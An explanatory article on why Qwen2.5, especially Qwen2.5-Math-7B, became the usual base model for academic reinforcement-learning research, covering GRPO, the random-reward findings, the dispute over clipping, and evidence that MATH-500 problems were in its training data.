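# Qwen2.5 as the standard base model in academic reinforcement learning research

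## How Qwen2.5 became the usual starting model

Qwen2.5 is a family of large language models that the Chinese technology company Alibaba released in September 2024. Anyone can download its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. During 2025 it became the usual starting point for academic research on reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model makes attempts and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Most of that research concerned mathematics, and much of it used one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The choice drew scrutiny in mid-2025, after researchers found that this model's test scores rose steeply even when its training rewards were random.

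### Pretraining, base models and verifiable rewards

A language model begins with pretraining, in which developers train a network to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across trillions of tokens of text. The network has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters ("7B" in a model's name means seven billion). Pretraining produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. After a mathematics question, it may continue with an answer or a second question, since both occur in its training text. Companies normally then train the base model on example dialogues so that it follows instructions, and they often add "Instruct" to the name of the finished version. Much of the academic RL work of 2025 skipped that step and started from the base model.

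The method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model answers a problem with a known solution, and a program compares its final answer with the key. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the reward is 1 if the two match and 0 if they do not. RLVR needs no human graders, and it saves computing power because researchers don't have to train a second network to judge quality. Mathematics suits the method because the answer is often a single number, which the model can put in a box for the program to find. The program ignores the reasoning before the box.

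The usual algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 as a cheaper relative of an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). For each problem the model samples a group of complete answers, called rollouts. GRPO scores each rollout against the others in its group. If the group has G rollouts, and their rewards have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of rollout i, whose reward is rᵢ, is

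$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the model samples four rollouts and the program gives them rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes the tokens of the first and last rollouts more likely and those of the middle two less likely. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so if a muddled argument reaches a correct answer, training reinforces the argument as well as the answer.

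GRPO also limits the size of each change, through a method called clipping. It multiplies the advantage by the ratio of a token's new probability to its probability when the model sampled the rollout. Once that ratio has moved outside a set band around 1 in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further doesn't increase the objective.

Under this formula, if all the rollouts in a group fail or all succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. With a group of sixteen, the size that DeepSeek used, a model that solves a problem one time in a hundred has roughly a 15 per cent chance of producing at least one correct answer, compared with 97 per cent for a model that solves it one time in five. RLVR therefore works best on a model that is already fairly good at the task.

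### What Alibaba released

Qwen2.5 was fairly good at mathematics before any RL. According to Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (December 2024), the company pretrained this general-purpose family on 18 trillion tokens, up from 7 trillion for the previous generation. The pretraining text already included the data Alibaba had assembled for its mathematical models, along with synthetic mathematics text written by other models. The open models come in seven sizes: 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B. Five of them have the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits almost any use, including commercial use. The 3B and 72B models have more restrictive licences from Alibaba.

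The Qwen2.5-Math models also came out in September 2024, in 1.5B, 7B and 72B sizes. According to *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the team continued pretraining the Qwen2.5 base models on more than a trillion tokens of mathematics. They used a classifier to find mathematical web pages and a small Qwen model to score their quality, and also included books, code and exam questions. A larger Qwen model then extracted and tidied question-and-answer pairs from this material and wrote new ones. Alibaba says it filtered test problems out of the data, but this claim was later disputed.

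Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a "base model" in the sense that it has not been trained to follow instructions or trained with RL to reason. But its training data included a very large number of questions followed by worked answers, which is the form an RLVR exercise takes.

The two reports' scores on MATH, a collection of competition-style problems, show the effect. MATH-500, the main test in the later debate, is a set of 500 of these problems. All the models below are base models, and the Llama models are from the American company Meta.

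| Base model | Score on MATH (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41.4 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 53.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.4 |

On this test the smallest mathematical Qwen beat a Llama model more than forty times its size.

### Adoption after DeepSeek-R1

The Qwen2.5 models had been available for a few months as strong open models when *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) made them a research standard. DeepSeek had applied GRPO to its own base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first training it on worked examples. It used one reward for correct answers and another for the required format. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. Its answers also grew much longer, with more passages that checked or revised earlier steps.

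Academic groups wanted to reproduce this but could not do so at full scale, because DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion parameters and the R1-Zero run used 512 GPUs for about 198 hours. They needed a smaller model, and DeepSeek's paper pointed to Qwen in two ways.

DeepSeek had released six small "distilled" models, made by fine-tuning existing models on about 800,000 examples from its own pipeline. Four started from Qwen2.5 models (Math-1.5B, Math-7B, 14B and 32B) and two from Llama. The fine-tuning trained the models to imitate the examples and involved no RL, so it doesn't show how Qwen responds to rewards. But it gave researchers small reasoning models built on Qwen. DeepScaleR, a 2025 project by Luo, Tan and colleagues, applied RL to the smallest of them, which was derived from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

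The paper also reported an R1-Zero-style RL run on a 32B Qwen model. Researchers trying to replicate the work now had a published result to beat, and a fair comparison required starting from the same model. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B using plain PPO and simple rule-based rewards. Its 32B model outscored DeepSeek's run on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and a set of graduate-level science questions, with a tenth of the training steps. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also started from Qwen2.5-32B, with changes to GRPO that included a looser upper limit on clipping.

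Other groups worked with smaller models. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version of GRPO that leaves out the division by the standard deviation. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) used ten base models, the most of any of these studies. More than half were Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5B to 32B, and the rest included Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models.

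By June, researchers in the field had noticed the pattern. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *OctoThinker*, wrote that the successes of this wave were "overwhelmingly limited to Qwen family". Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, called Qwen models the "de facto choice" for RLVR research in the open-source community, and cited ten recent papers that based their conclusions on experiments mainly with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A month later, Wu and colleagues wrote that earlier work on mathematical reasoning had focused predominantly on Qwen2.5, and chose their own test models accordingly. These separate groups of specialists agree, but their judgements do not measure market share.

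### Why researchers chose it

Shao and colleagues attribute the preference for Qwen2.5 to its open weights and high scores on reasoning tasks. Researchers need open weights because RL changes them, which rules out models available only through a company's interface. Llama's weights were also available, so openness alone cannot explain the preference.

Qwen2.5 also comes in several sizes, so a group can develop an idea on the 1.5B model and repeat it at 7B or 32B within the same family. The researcher Nathan Lambert noted in a May 2025 post for the newsletter Interconnects, *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, that academic RLVR projects mostly run on far less computing power than the leading companies use. That gap has not closed since. According to its title, *Ring-Zero* (2026) applies R1-Zero-style RL at a trillion parameters, more than a hundred times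 the size of a 7B model. Alibaba also encouraged the use of Qwen2.5 as a starting model. Qwen's model card for Qwen2.5-Math-7B recommends the base version as the better starting point for fine-tuning.

Lambert observes that RLVR produces its largest gains on tests like MATH when it is applied to the Qwen2.5 base models. This gave researchers another reason to use them, since a new training method needs a visible improvement to be worth publishing. Some methods improved Qwen's scores with a single training problem or with no answer key at all. Publication can then reinforce the choice of Qwen. A method tried on Llama might show little improvement and go unpublished, while the same method tried on Qwen becomes a paper, which the next group uses as its baseline.

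### Qwen and Llama under the same training

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) ran the cleanest early test of how much of the gain from RL comes from the model and how much from the method. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, they gave Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B identical RL training on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They chose Countdown because it requires search but very little mathematical knowledge. Both models started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of PPO, Qwen solved about 60 per cent of the puzzles and Llama about 30.

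Gandhi and colleagues looked for the cause in four problem-solving habits: checking intermediate results, abandoning an approach that fails (backtracking), setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before any RL, all four appeared far more often in Qwen's answers than in Llama's, and more often than in those of the much larger Llama-3.1-70B.

That is only a correlation, since the two companies' models differ in many other ways. To test for a causal link, the group briefly fine-tuned Llama on solutions that displayed the habits. Llama then matched or exceeded Qwen in the RL that followed. The fine-tuning worked equally well when all the solutions reached wrong answers. Fine-tuning on meaningless filler of the same length left Llama at 30 to 35 per cent, which rules out longer answers alone as the explanation.

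In a further experiment, Llama again kept pace with Qwen after continued pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web text rich in the four habits. The same amount of text in the same format, but with few of the habits, helped little. A Qwen model had rewritten both sets of text, so Qwen's style cannot explain the difference in results. This is good evidence that the habits cause the improvement, at least on the Countdown puzzle and at the 3B size. Competition mathematics also requires knowledge, which Countdown was chosen to exclude.

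Wang and colleagues trained the same two models on ordinary mathematics problems, this time using GRPO with sixteen rollouts per problem. Qwen improved on every test, while Llama gained little and got worse on one test. Llama's outputs tended to start with a boxed answer and then repeat themselves until they hit the length limit.

Their remedy used about 26,000 times as much text as the Countdown experiment by Gandhi and colleagues. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on another 200 billion tokens, nearly three-quarters of them from a refined collection of mathematical web pages, and then on 20 billion more in three separate branches with different mixtures of worked solutions. Before any RL, Llama's score on MATH-500 rose from 7.4 per cent to 25.8 in the branch with long worked solutions, 30.8 in a mixed branch and 31.4 in the branch with short ones. After RL, the long-solution branch performed about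 as well as Qwen2.5-3B.

Llama can therefore be made to respond to RL as Qwen does if it is first trained on suitable text. The quality of that text mattered. In a smaller trial with 20 billion tokens, one popular mathematical collection led to only marginal gains after RL, while another led to large ones. A base model's score can be a poor guide to its performance after RL. The long-solution branch had the lowest MATH-500 score of the three before RL but finished slightly ahead of the other two.

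## The case that training strengthens existing habits

If a model's gains from RL depend mostly on habits it already has, a bad reward might work almost as well as a good one, as long as training still brings those habits out. In June 2025 Shao and colleagues tested this idea by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that carried less and less information about the right answer, including one assigned at random. The model's score on MATH-500 rose with every reward they tried.

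### Five rewards for one model

The training problems came from the DeepScaleR project. Each run used GRPO with sixteen rollouts per problem, lasted 300 steps and took about a day on eight GPUs. Shao and colleagues varied only the rule that gave each rollout a reward of 1 or 0. The model scored 49.4 per cent before training.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True | The correct answer | 29.1 |
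| Majority vote | The model's most common answer in 64 attempts before training | 27.1 |
| Wrong label | The model's most common answer, on problems where that answer was wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Anything at all in the answer box | 13.8 |

Randomly rewarding 70, 30 or even 0.1 per cent of rollouts also raised the score by 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. At 0.1 per cent, about 98 in every 100 groups contain no reward and so have no effect on the model. When the researchers set the probability to zero, training had no effect, as expected from GRPO's formula.

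The exact sizes of these gains are less certain than they appear in the table. After 150 steps the format run scored 71.4 per cent and the random run 65.0, but by step 300 their order had reversed. Lambert, a co-author of the paper, gave different gains in the May 2025 post for Interconnects: 24.6 points for true rewards, 15.8 for random ones and 19.8 for format. In both sets of figures, random rewards produced well over half of the gain from true ones.

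Shao and colleagues got different results when they repeated the training on two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models and on several versions of Llama and of OLMo 2, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, also publishes the training data. The general-purpose Qwen models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. The OLMo models improved significantly only with true rewards. Spurious rewards mostly either barely changed the Llama models' performance or made it worse.

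The gains also shrank on newer problems. On AIME 2024, true rewards added 15.3 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score, and the three spurious rewards each added about 10. On AIME 2025, which appeared after all the models in the study were released, true rewards kept a clear advantage, while the other four rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. AIME has only 30 questions, and Shao and colleagues warn that differences below about two points may mean nothing. They suggest that the 2025 problems are less like what Qwen learned in pretraining, so spurious rewards have less to bring out. A model that had memorised the older problems would show the same pattern.

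### Code reasoning

To explain why Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained and Llama did not, Shao and colleagues compared the models' answers before any RL. In 65 per cent of its answers to MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code and then predicted the output, although it could not run code. Shao and colleagues call this code reasoning. When asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), for example, the model wrote a short program, predicted the output as 10.816653826391969, and then gave the correct exact answer, 3√13. The Llama models and the OLMo 2 base model wrote no code.

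Qwen2.5-Math-7B was more accurate when it used code, getting 60.9 per cent of those answers right. For answers without code, the paper's main table gives an accuracy of 35.0 per cent, but its introduction gives 28.0 per cent. Only the lower figure is consistent with the model's overall score of 49.4 per cent.

With most of the rewards, the share of answers containing code reached about 90 per cent within 15 steps of training. With random rewards it rose more slowly but ended as high as 95.6 per cent. With true rewards it rose sharply at first, then fell as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language. Averaged across the rewards, 58 per cent of the net gain came from problems on which the model had switched from language to code.

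These are correlations, and the model might have used code on easier problems. Shao and colleagues therefore forced the model to use code, without any training, by starting every answer with "Let's solve this using Python."

| Model | Normal score on MATH-500 (%) | Score when forced to use Python (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6 | 22.2 |
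| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8 | 15.2 |

Adding one sentence to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.0 points, more than 300 steps of training with the format reward did. The same sentence cut the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B's score by almost half. This model already used code in 92 per cent of its answers but did worse with code than without it, and almost all of its improvement under RL came from problems on which it stopped using code. The useful habit therefore differs even between two Qwen models of the same size.

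The researchers also tried the reverse, giving a reward only if the answer did not contain the word "python". Under this condition the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as the code explanation predicts. But the wrong-label reward raised its MATH-500 score as much as before, though it helped less on harder tests. True rewards still worked too. Shao and colleagues report no such test for random rewards, and one would be hard to design because a reward that also depends on avoiding code is no longer random.

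Code reasoning can explain only part of the effect. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B had used code on every problem and kept the 60.9 per cent accuracy it has when using code, its score would have risen by 11.5 points. Forcing it to use code added 15.0 points, while training with random rewards added 21.4. Shao and colleagues present code as one of several habits, and they tested another. Qwen2.5-Math models tend to repeat themselves, so the researchers rewarded any answer in which no string appeared more than ten times. This also raised scores on MATH-500, without any check on correctness. They offer two guesses about why training on wrong labels helps: many wrong answers are close to the right one, so the reasoning behind them is largely sound, and the model must at least produce a readable answer to earn the reward.

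The habit of writing code probably comes from pretraining. When the researchers changed the numbers in a test problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote much the same program. When they reworded a problem about converting 999 to base six as a story about counting objects, the model stopped using code, even though it began by restating the same task. The researchers infer that it had seen many similar questions with code solutions attached. Lambert went further in the Interconnects post, concluding that Qwen had in effect trained on the test's questions with different numbers.

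### How a coin toss could favour a habit

A format reward can encourage the habit of using code if answers that use code also tend to end with a filled box. A random reward has no such connection to the text. Even if most of the randomly rewarded answers are correct, that doesn't explain why random rewards help, because GRPO also penalises answers with below-average rewards, and most of those are correct too.

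The advantages in a group always add up to zero. When the rewards are random, no rollout has a better chance than another, so the expected advantage of each is zero as well. Let R be the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, and ∇R the change to the model's parameters that would raise it. Because the advantage A has nothing to do with the text, the average update without clipping is

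$$\mathbb{E}[A\,\nabla R] = \mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla R] = 0$$

Individual updates still move the model, but in no consistent direction.

Shao and colleagues argue that clipping breaks this balance. Their runs made eight updates from each batch of rollouts, so a token's probability could drift from its old value before the model sampled new answers. They set the clipping limit at 0.2, so clipping can take effect once the ratio of the new probability to the old one rises above 1.2 or falls below 0.8. Above 1.2, only updates that lower the probability still count, so on average training brings it back down, while below 0.8 only updates that raise it count, so on average training brings it back up.

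The clipping band extends 20% either side of a token's old probability, but no probability can exceed 1, so clipping affects likely and rare tokens differently. A token with an old probability of 0.50 has a band from 0.40 to 0.60, and clipping can limit its movement in both directions. A token at 0.85 has a floor of 0.68 and a ceiling of 1.02, which it can never reach, so clipping can limit its fall but not its rise. The same is true of every token with an old probability above about 0.83. A rare token at 0.02 has a band from 0.016 to 0.024, so even a tiny rise takes it past the ceiling. Each new batch of rollouts sets new bands around the current probabilities, and over many batches the likely tokens should become even more likely.

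On this account, clipping strengthens whatever a model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to write code, which helps it answer correctly, so its score rises. Llama models have no comparably useful habit to strengthen.

Shao and colleagues tested the idea by training on random rewards with and without clipping. With clipping, the average probability of the sampled tokens rose during training, and so did the use of code. Without it, token probabilities stayed roughly level and scores did not improve on average. But in two of the three versions without clipping, the researchers avoided it by making only one update per batch. These runs were stable, but they made an eighth as many updates, so the model might have changed little in any case. In the third version, the researchers deleted the clipping step from the training code. Those runs were erratic, and some reached high scores.

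A few lucky runs are enough to show that random rewards can produce a gain without clipping. Shao and colleagues therefore called the clipping explanation a conjecture in the first version of their paper and left the exact mechanism to future work. They have since become more confident, and they attribute the result to a "clipping bias" in both the abstract of the February 2026 revision and the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

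### The dispute over clipping

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) reject that explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026, another major conference, and one of its six authors works for Alibaba. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards set by a fair coin flip, using the same problems, learning rate, group size and clipping limit as Shao and colleagues. Contrary to the earlier results, scores often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. The two setups may not match exactly, because Chen and colleagues say the earlier prompt did not tell the model to box its answer, while Shao and colleagues say it did.

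Chen and colleagues also argue that clipping has too small an effect to matter. In their runs it affected about 0.1 per cent of tokens on average and never more than 0.2 per cent. They calculate from that rate and their training settings that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction that clipping makes.

This calculation is limited because it compares average sizes and ignores direction. Under random rewards, the unclipped part averages zero, so its updates largely cancel over time, while small updates in a constant direction add up. If the random steps are 17 times as large as the steady ones, the total steady movement matches the typical random movement after roughly 17², or 289, updates. The calculation doesn't show how much of the clipping correction is steady, so it doesn't support the clipping theory either.

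The unclipped runs are better evidence against it, because both groups saw scores rise in some of them, and Chen and colleagues saw this often. Chen and colleagues also measured how widely the model spread its probability over different outputs. The outputs became more uniform with clipping, as Shao and colleagues had predicted, and more varied without it, yet scores could still rise in the unclipped runs. Clipping therefore seems to concentrate a model on its most likely outputs, but that concentration is neither necessary for a gain nor enough to produce one. When Chen and colleagues replaced the training problems with harder ones from past AIME contests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score fluctuated with little meaningful improvement.

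Their own explanation starts from the strength of the model. Suppose that n of the G rollouts in a group are correct. With true rewards, the correct rollouts together earn n(G − n)/G more than they would if each had received the group's average reward. Chen and colleagues treat this amount as the useful signal and ask how much of it a coin toss destroys. The expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] = \frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

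A strong model gives few wrong answers that a coin flip could reward by mistake, so its loss is smaller. In a group of sixteen answers, the loss is 4 when eight are correct. When fourteen are correct, it is only 1.75 and varies less from one group to the next. This fits the paper's observation that training curves are smoother for models that start near 70 per cent accuracy than for models that start near 50.

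But the formula is symmetrical, so a model with two correct answers in sixteen also loses only 1.75. Chen and colleagues reply that the kind of error matters, because as a model gets stronger, less of its loss comes from groups in which rewarded wrong answers outnumber unrewarded correct ones. A harder problem to answer is that the expected loss exactly equals the useful signal, so on average coin-toss rewards leave nothing that favours correct answers. The argument explains why random rewards might do a strong model little harm, but not why they would improve it.

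The quality of the rollouts also cannot fully explain the gains. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two checkpoints of an OLMo 2 model on the same rollouts with the same random rewards, and the later checkpoint gained more.

### Whether the effect extends beyond Qwen

Chen and colleagues claim more broadly that gains from random rewards are not limited to Qwen or to contaminated models. They base this on two further models. One, QwQ-32B, improved steadily on the AIME problems early in training, but it is a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, so its gains can't show that the effect extends beyond Qwen.

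The other is R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of DeepSeek's two distilled Llama models. It improved with random rewards, both with and without clipping. In an unclipped run, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent within 100 steps, but training became unstable around step 150 and the score dropped sharply. This is a counterexample to the idea that only Qwen models can gain from random rewards, although heavy training on worked reasoning had already made the model very different from the ordinary Llama models that Shao and colleagues tested.

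The model's starting score is suspiciously low. DeepSeek reported 89.1 per cent for the same model on MATH-500, more than 12 points above its score even after the gain. A likely reason is a shorter limit on answer length. DeepSeek allowed up to 32,768 tokens, while Chen and colleagues describe a limit of 8,192 for their rollouts, and a reasoning model that runs out of space before giving its answer scores zero, however good its reasoning. If so, training that only led the model to finish sooner would look like an improvement in mathematics.

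The Llama result doesn't rule out contamination either, because Chen and colleagues say that both its base model and its teacher model show contamination on MATH-500. They also note that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B may be contaminated but did not make similar gains in their runs. At most, this shows that contamination alone is not enough to produce the gains. Shao and colleagues did see the 1.5B model improve with random rewards, but only later in training.

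Experiments on noisy rewards also give reason to doubt that the effect is general. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic reward checking. In one, Qwen2.5-7B still learned well when the researchers reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of the training questions. At 50 per cent, where the right and wrong signals cancel out, it learned nothing. That study used PPO, which normally clips its updates as GRPO does, so clipping alone didn't produce a gain even in a Qwen model. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself on newly generated arithmetic problems, it improved steadily with true rewards, while random ones made training unstable.

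## The case that Qwen had memorised the test problems

Wu and colleagues used new arithmetic problems because they suspected that Qwen2.5 had already seen the old ones. MATH-500's problems, often with full solutions, were on the web when Alibaba gathered its training text. Researchers call training data contaminated when it includes test problems or close copies of them. If Qwen's data was contaminated, random rewards might have raised its score by leading it to recall memorised answers, and the gains would be poor evidence of reasoning.

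### Finishing a problem from its opening words

Alibaba has not released the training data, so outsiders can't search it for the test problems. Wu and colleagues instead cut each problem off partway, had the model continue the text, and counted how often it reproduced the rest word for word. The model always chose its most likely next token, so random sampling did not affect the results.

One MATH-500 problem begins "Suppose a and b are different prime numbers greater than". From those words, Qwen2.5-Math-7B produced the rest of the problem exactly, with the number 2 followed by a question about how many whole-number divisors a(2a + b) − 2a² + ab has. The opening words give no hint of that expression. The model then simplified it to 2ab, gave the correct answer, 8, and wrote a short Python program as a check.

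The table gives the share of problems that each base model completed word for word from the first 60 per cent of the text.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC (an American school contest) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva Math (2022) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
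| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A model can guess how some problems end without having seen them. Given the first 80 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Llama completed 17.8 per cent of the problems and Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 65.8 per cent. Llama may have seen some of them too, so its rate is a rough upper estimate of what guessing achieves. On LiveMathBench, also given the first 80 per cent of each problem, both models completed 5 per cent, so there is no sign that Qwen guesses better because it is better at mathematics. When given only the first 40 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Llama completed 0.6 per cent and Qwen still completed 39.2 per cent.

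Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6 per cent of the MATH-500 problems correctly when it saw only 60 per cent of the text. Llama answered 2.4 per cent correctly, but this comparison is weak evidence because the Llama base model answered only 1.6 per cent correctly in this set-up when it saw the whole problem. The AIME 2024 result is stronger evidence, as Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered four of the 30 problems correctly whether it saw all of the text or only the first 40 per cent.

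The completions are strong evidence that Qwen2.5's training data contained much of MATH-500. They don't show how the problems got there, and a model that can recite a question may not have memorised its answer. Qwen worked out the answer in the example above.

A low completion rate is also weak evidence that a model has not seen the test problems. When Wu and colleagues ran the same audit on the next generation, Qwen3, the base version of Qwen3-8B completed 32.0 per cent of MATH-500 problems from the first 60 per cent of their text. The version that Alibaba had trained further for users completed 5.8 per cent, although it had the same pretraining.

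### Test problems with changed numbers

Two months before the audit, Lambert had offered the milder explanation that Qwen trained on the test's questions with different numbers. In the Interconnects post's example, the test question is to find the degree of a polynomial that includes the terms 5x³ and 2πx⁴. The question in the training text is worded the same way, but the polynomial has πx³ and 8x⁴. The explanation rests partly on the finding that the model stayed accurate when researchers changed the numbers in test problems.

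Such altered copies could have come from the problems that Alibaba had a Qwen model write, and Alibaba's filter for test problems could have missed them if it looked only for matching text. But altered copies alone can't explain the audit's results, because a model that had seen only those would finish a problem with the wrong numbers. Some exact copies almost certainly got past the filter too.

It matters whether the gains came from stored answers or a learned method, because a method is harder to dismiss as cheating. A stored answer is useless once the numbers in a problem change. Qwen coped with new numbers, so at least part of what it had learned from such problems was a method for solving them.

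### Arithmetic that no model had seen

A contaminated test doesn't prove that contamination caused the gains. Wu and colleagues wanted to distinguish contamination from a rival explanation, that Qwen is good enough at mathematics for even a meaningless reward to help. They reasoned that if ability were the cause, random rewards should also work on problems the model could not have seen.

They wrote a program, RandomCalculation, to produce such problems. It takes whole numbers up to 100, with fractions, squares and cubes made from them, and joins them at random using the four operations of arithmetic, in up to 20 steps. One of the five-step problems is

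$$45^2 - \frac{94}{6} \Big/ \left(\frac{76}{4} \Big/ \frac{19}{5} - 35^3\right) + 81^2$$

and its answer is 8586.00036544592.

A model rarely gets every decimal right, so a reward of 1 or 0 would nearly always be 0. Wu and colleagues therefore gave partial credit. If the model answers a and the correct value is b, the reward is

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

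where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The first deduction is for absolute error and the second for relative error. An answer of 8,000 to the problem above loses the full 0.5 for the first but only 0.03 for the second. It earns 0.47 despite missing by 586.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, with separate runs for five-step and ten-step problems. With true rewards, its score eventually passed the untrained model's best-of-16 score, which counts only the best of 16 attempts. Random rewards gave no reliable gain. They produced a small improvement on five-step problems, which the researchers attributed to the model learning the answer format, but this faded on ten-step problems. Inverted rewards, which favour wrong answers, made the score collapse. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never passed its own best-of-16 score, even with true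 rewards.

Wu and colleagues conclude that Qwen is stronger at mathematics than Llama, but that this strength did not cause the gains from random rewards on MATH-500. The experiment doesn't support quite so firm a conclusion. Long sums test accurate calculation, while competition problems also test the choice of method. A habit such as code reasoning could help with the choice of method and do nothing for the sums, so the lack of a gain here could also fit an explanation based on habits. The experiment also uses a graded reward, which reflects how close each answer came and so gives true rewards an advantage over random ones that they don't have in ordinary RLVR.

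Wu and colleagues changed the training problems as well as the test. A closer comparison would keep the usual training problems and test the model on new competition questions. The AIME results from Shao and colleagues come close to this. Spurious rewards helped much more on the 2024 contest than on the 2025 contest. Given the first 60 per cent of a problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete a fifth of the 2024 problems and none of the 2025 ones. This is better evidence for memorisation than the arithmetic results, although both contests have few problems.

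Wu and colleagues also cite the probabilities the model gave to the numbers in its answers as evidence of memorisation. These were high on MATH-500, both before and after training with random rewards, but more scattered on ten-step arithmetic. However, a competent model that has just written "2 × 2 × 2 =" will give 8 a high probability whether or not it was trained on the problem, and the digits of a long decimal are hard for any model to predict.

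### Looking for the memory inside the network

If Qwen had memorised so much of the test, it would be expected to start with a score higher than 49.4 per cent. The score was low partly because of the chat template, the markup placed around each question. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, presented at ICML 2026, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that the model also had answers stored in its network that it didn't reliably retrieve until training with spurious rewards made retrieval more reliable. Two of the paper's eight authors work for Alibaba, but the paper is not a company statement.

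The first test measured perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 1 means certainty, and 10 means as much doubt as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on wrong labels, its perplexity on the correct answers to MATH-500 fell, while its perplexity on the full texts rose. For Llama and OLMo 2, both rose. On LiveMathBench, Qwen's perplexity on the answers stayed high.

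One would expect this if training improved the model's recall of particular answers but somewhat weakened its general grasp of language. But the scores of Llama and OLMo 2 stayed low throughout, so the comparison can't show how perplexity would change in a model that had improved by reasoning better.

Yan and colleagues then looked for where retrieval happens. Qwen2.5-Math-7B passes each token through 28 layers in turn. The researchers swapped internal signals between the trained and untrained versions and traced the effect to layers 18 to 20. They then intervened in the trained model, mostly on problems it had got wrong before training and right afterwards. In the table, "restoring" a layer means putting back the original weights in the part of the layer that researchers associate with stored facts.

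| Intervention | Problems | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore layers 18–20 | Improved, MATH-500 | 98 | 86 |
| Restore layers 18–20 | Improved, Minerva Math | 88 | 72 |
| Restore layers 21–22 | Improved, MATH-500 | 98 | 92 |
| Weaken 50 neurons in layer 19 if a detector flags the problem | Improved, MATH-500 | 100 | 85.2 |
| The same | All of LiveMathBench | 21 | 21 |

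They also scaled just ten neurons in layer 18. Turning them up raised accuracy on the two supposedly contaminated sets by 4.4 points, and turning them down lowered it by 3.8. The scaling had no consistent effect on LiveMathBench.

The interventions work in both directions, but their effects are modest. The detector flagged 79 of the 128 improved MATH-500 problems. Weakening the neurons made the model fail only 19 of the 128, so about 85 per cent of the improvements survived. Yan and colleagues say the memory is partly spread over other layers. Much of the gain may also be unrelated to memory.

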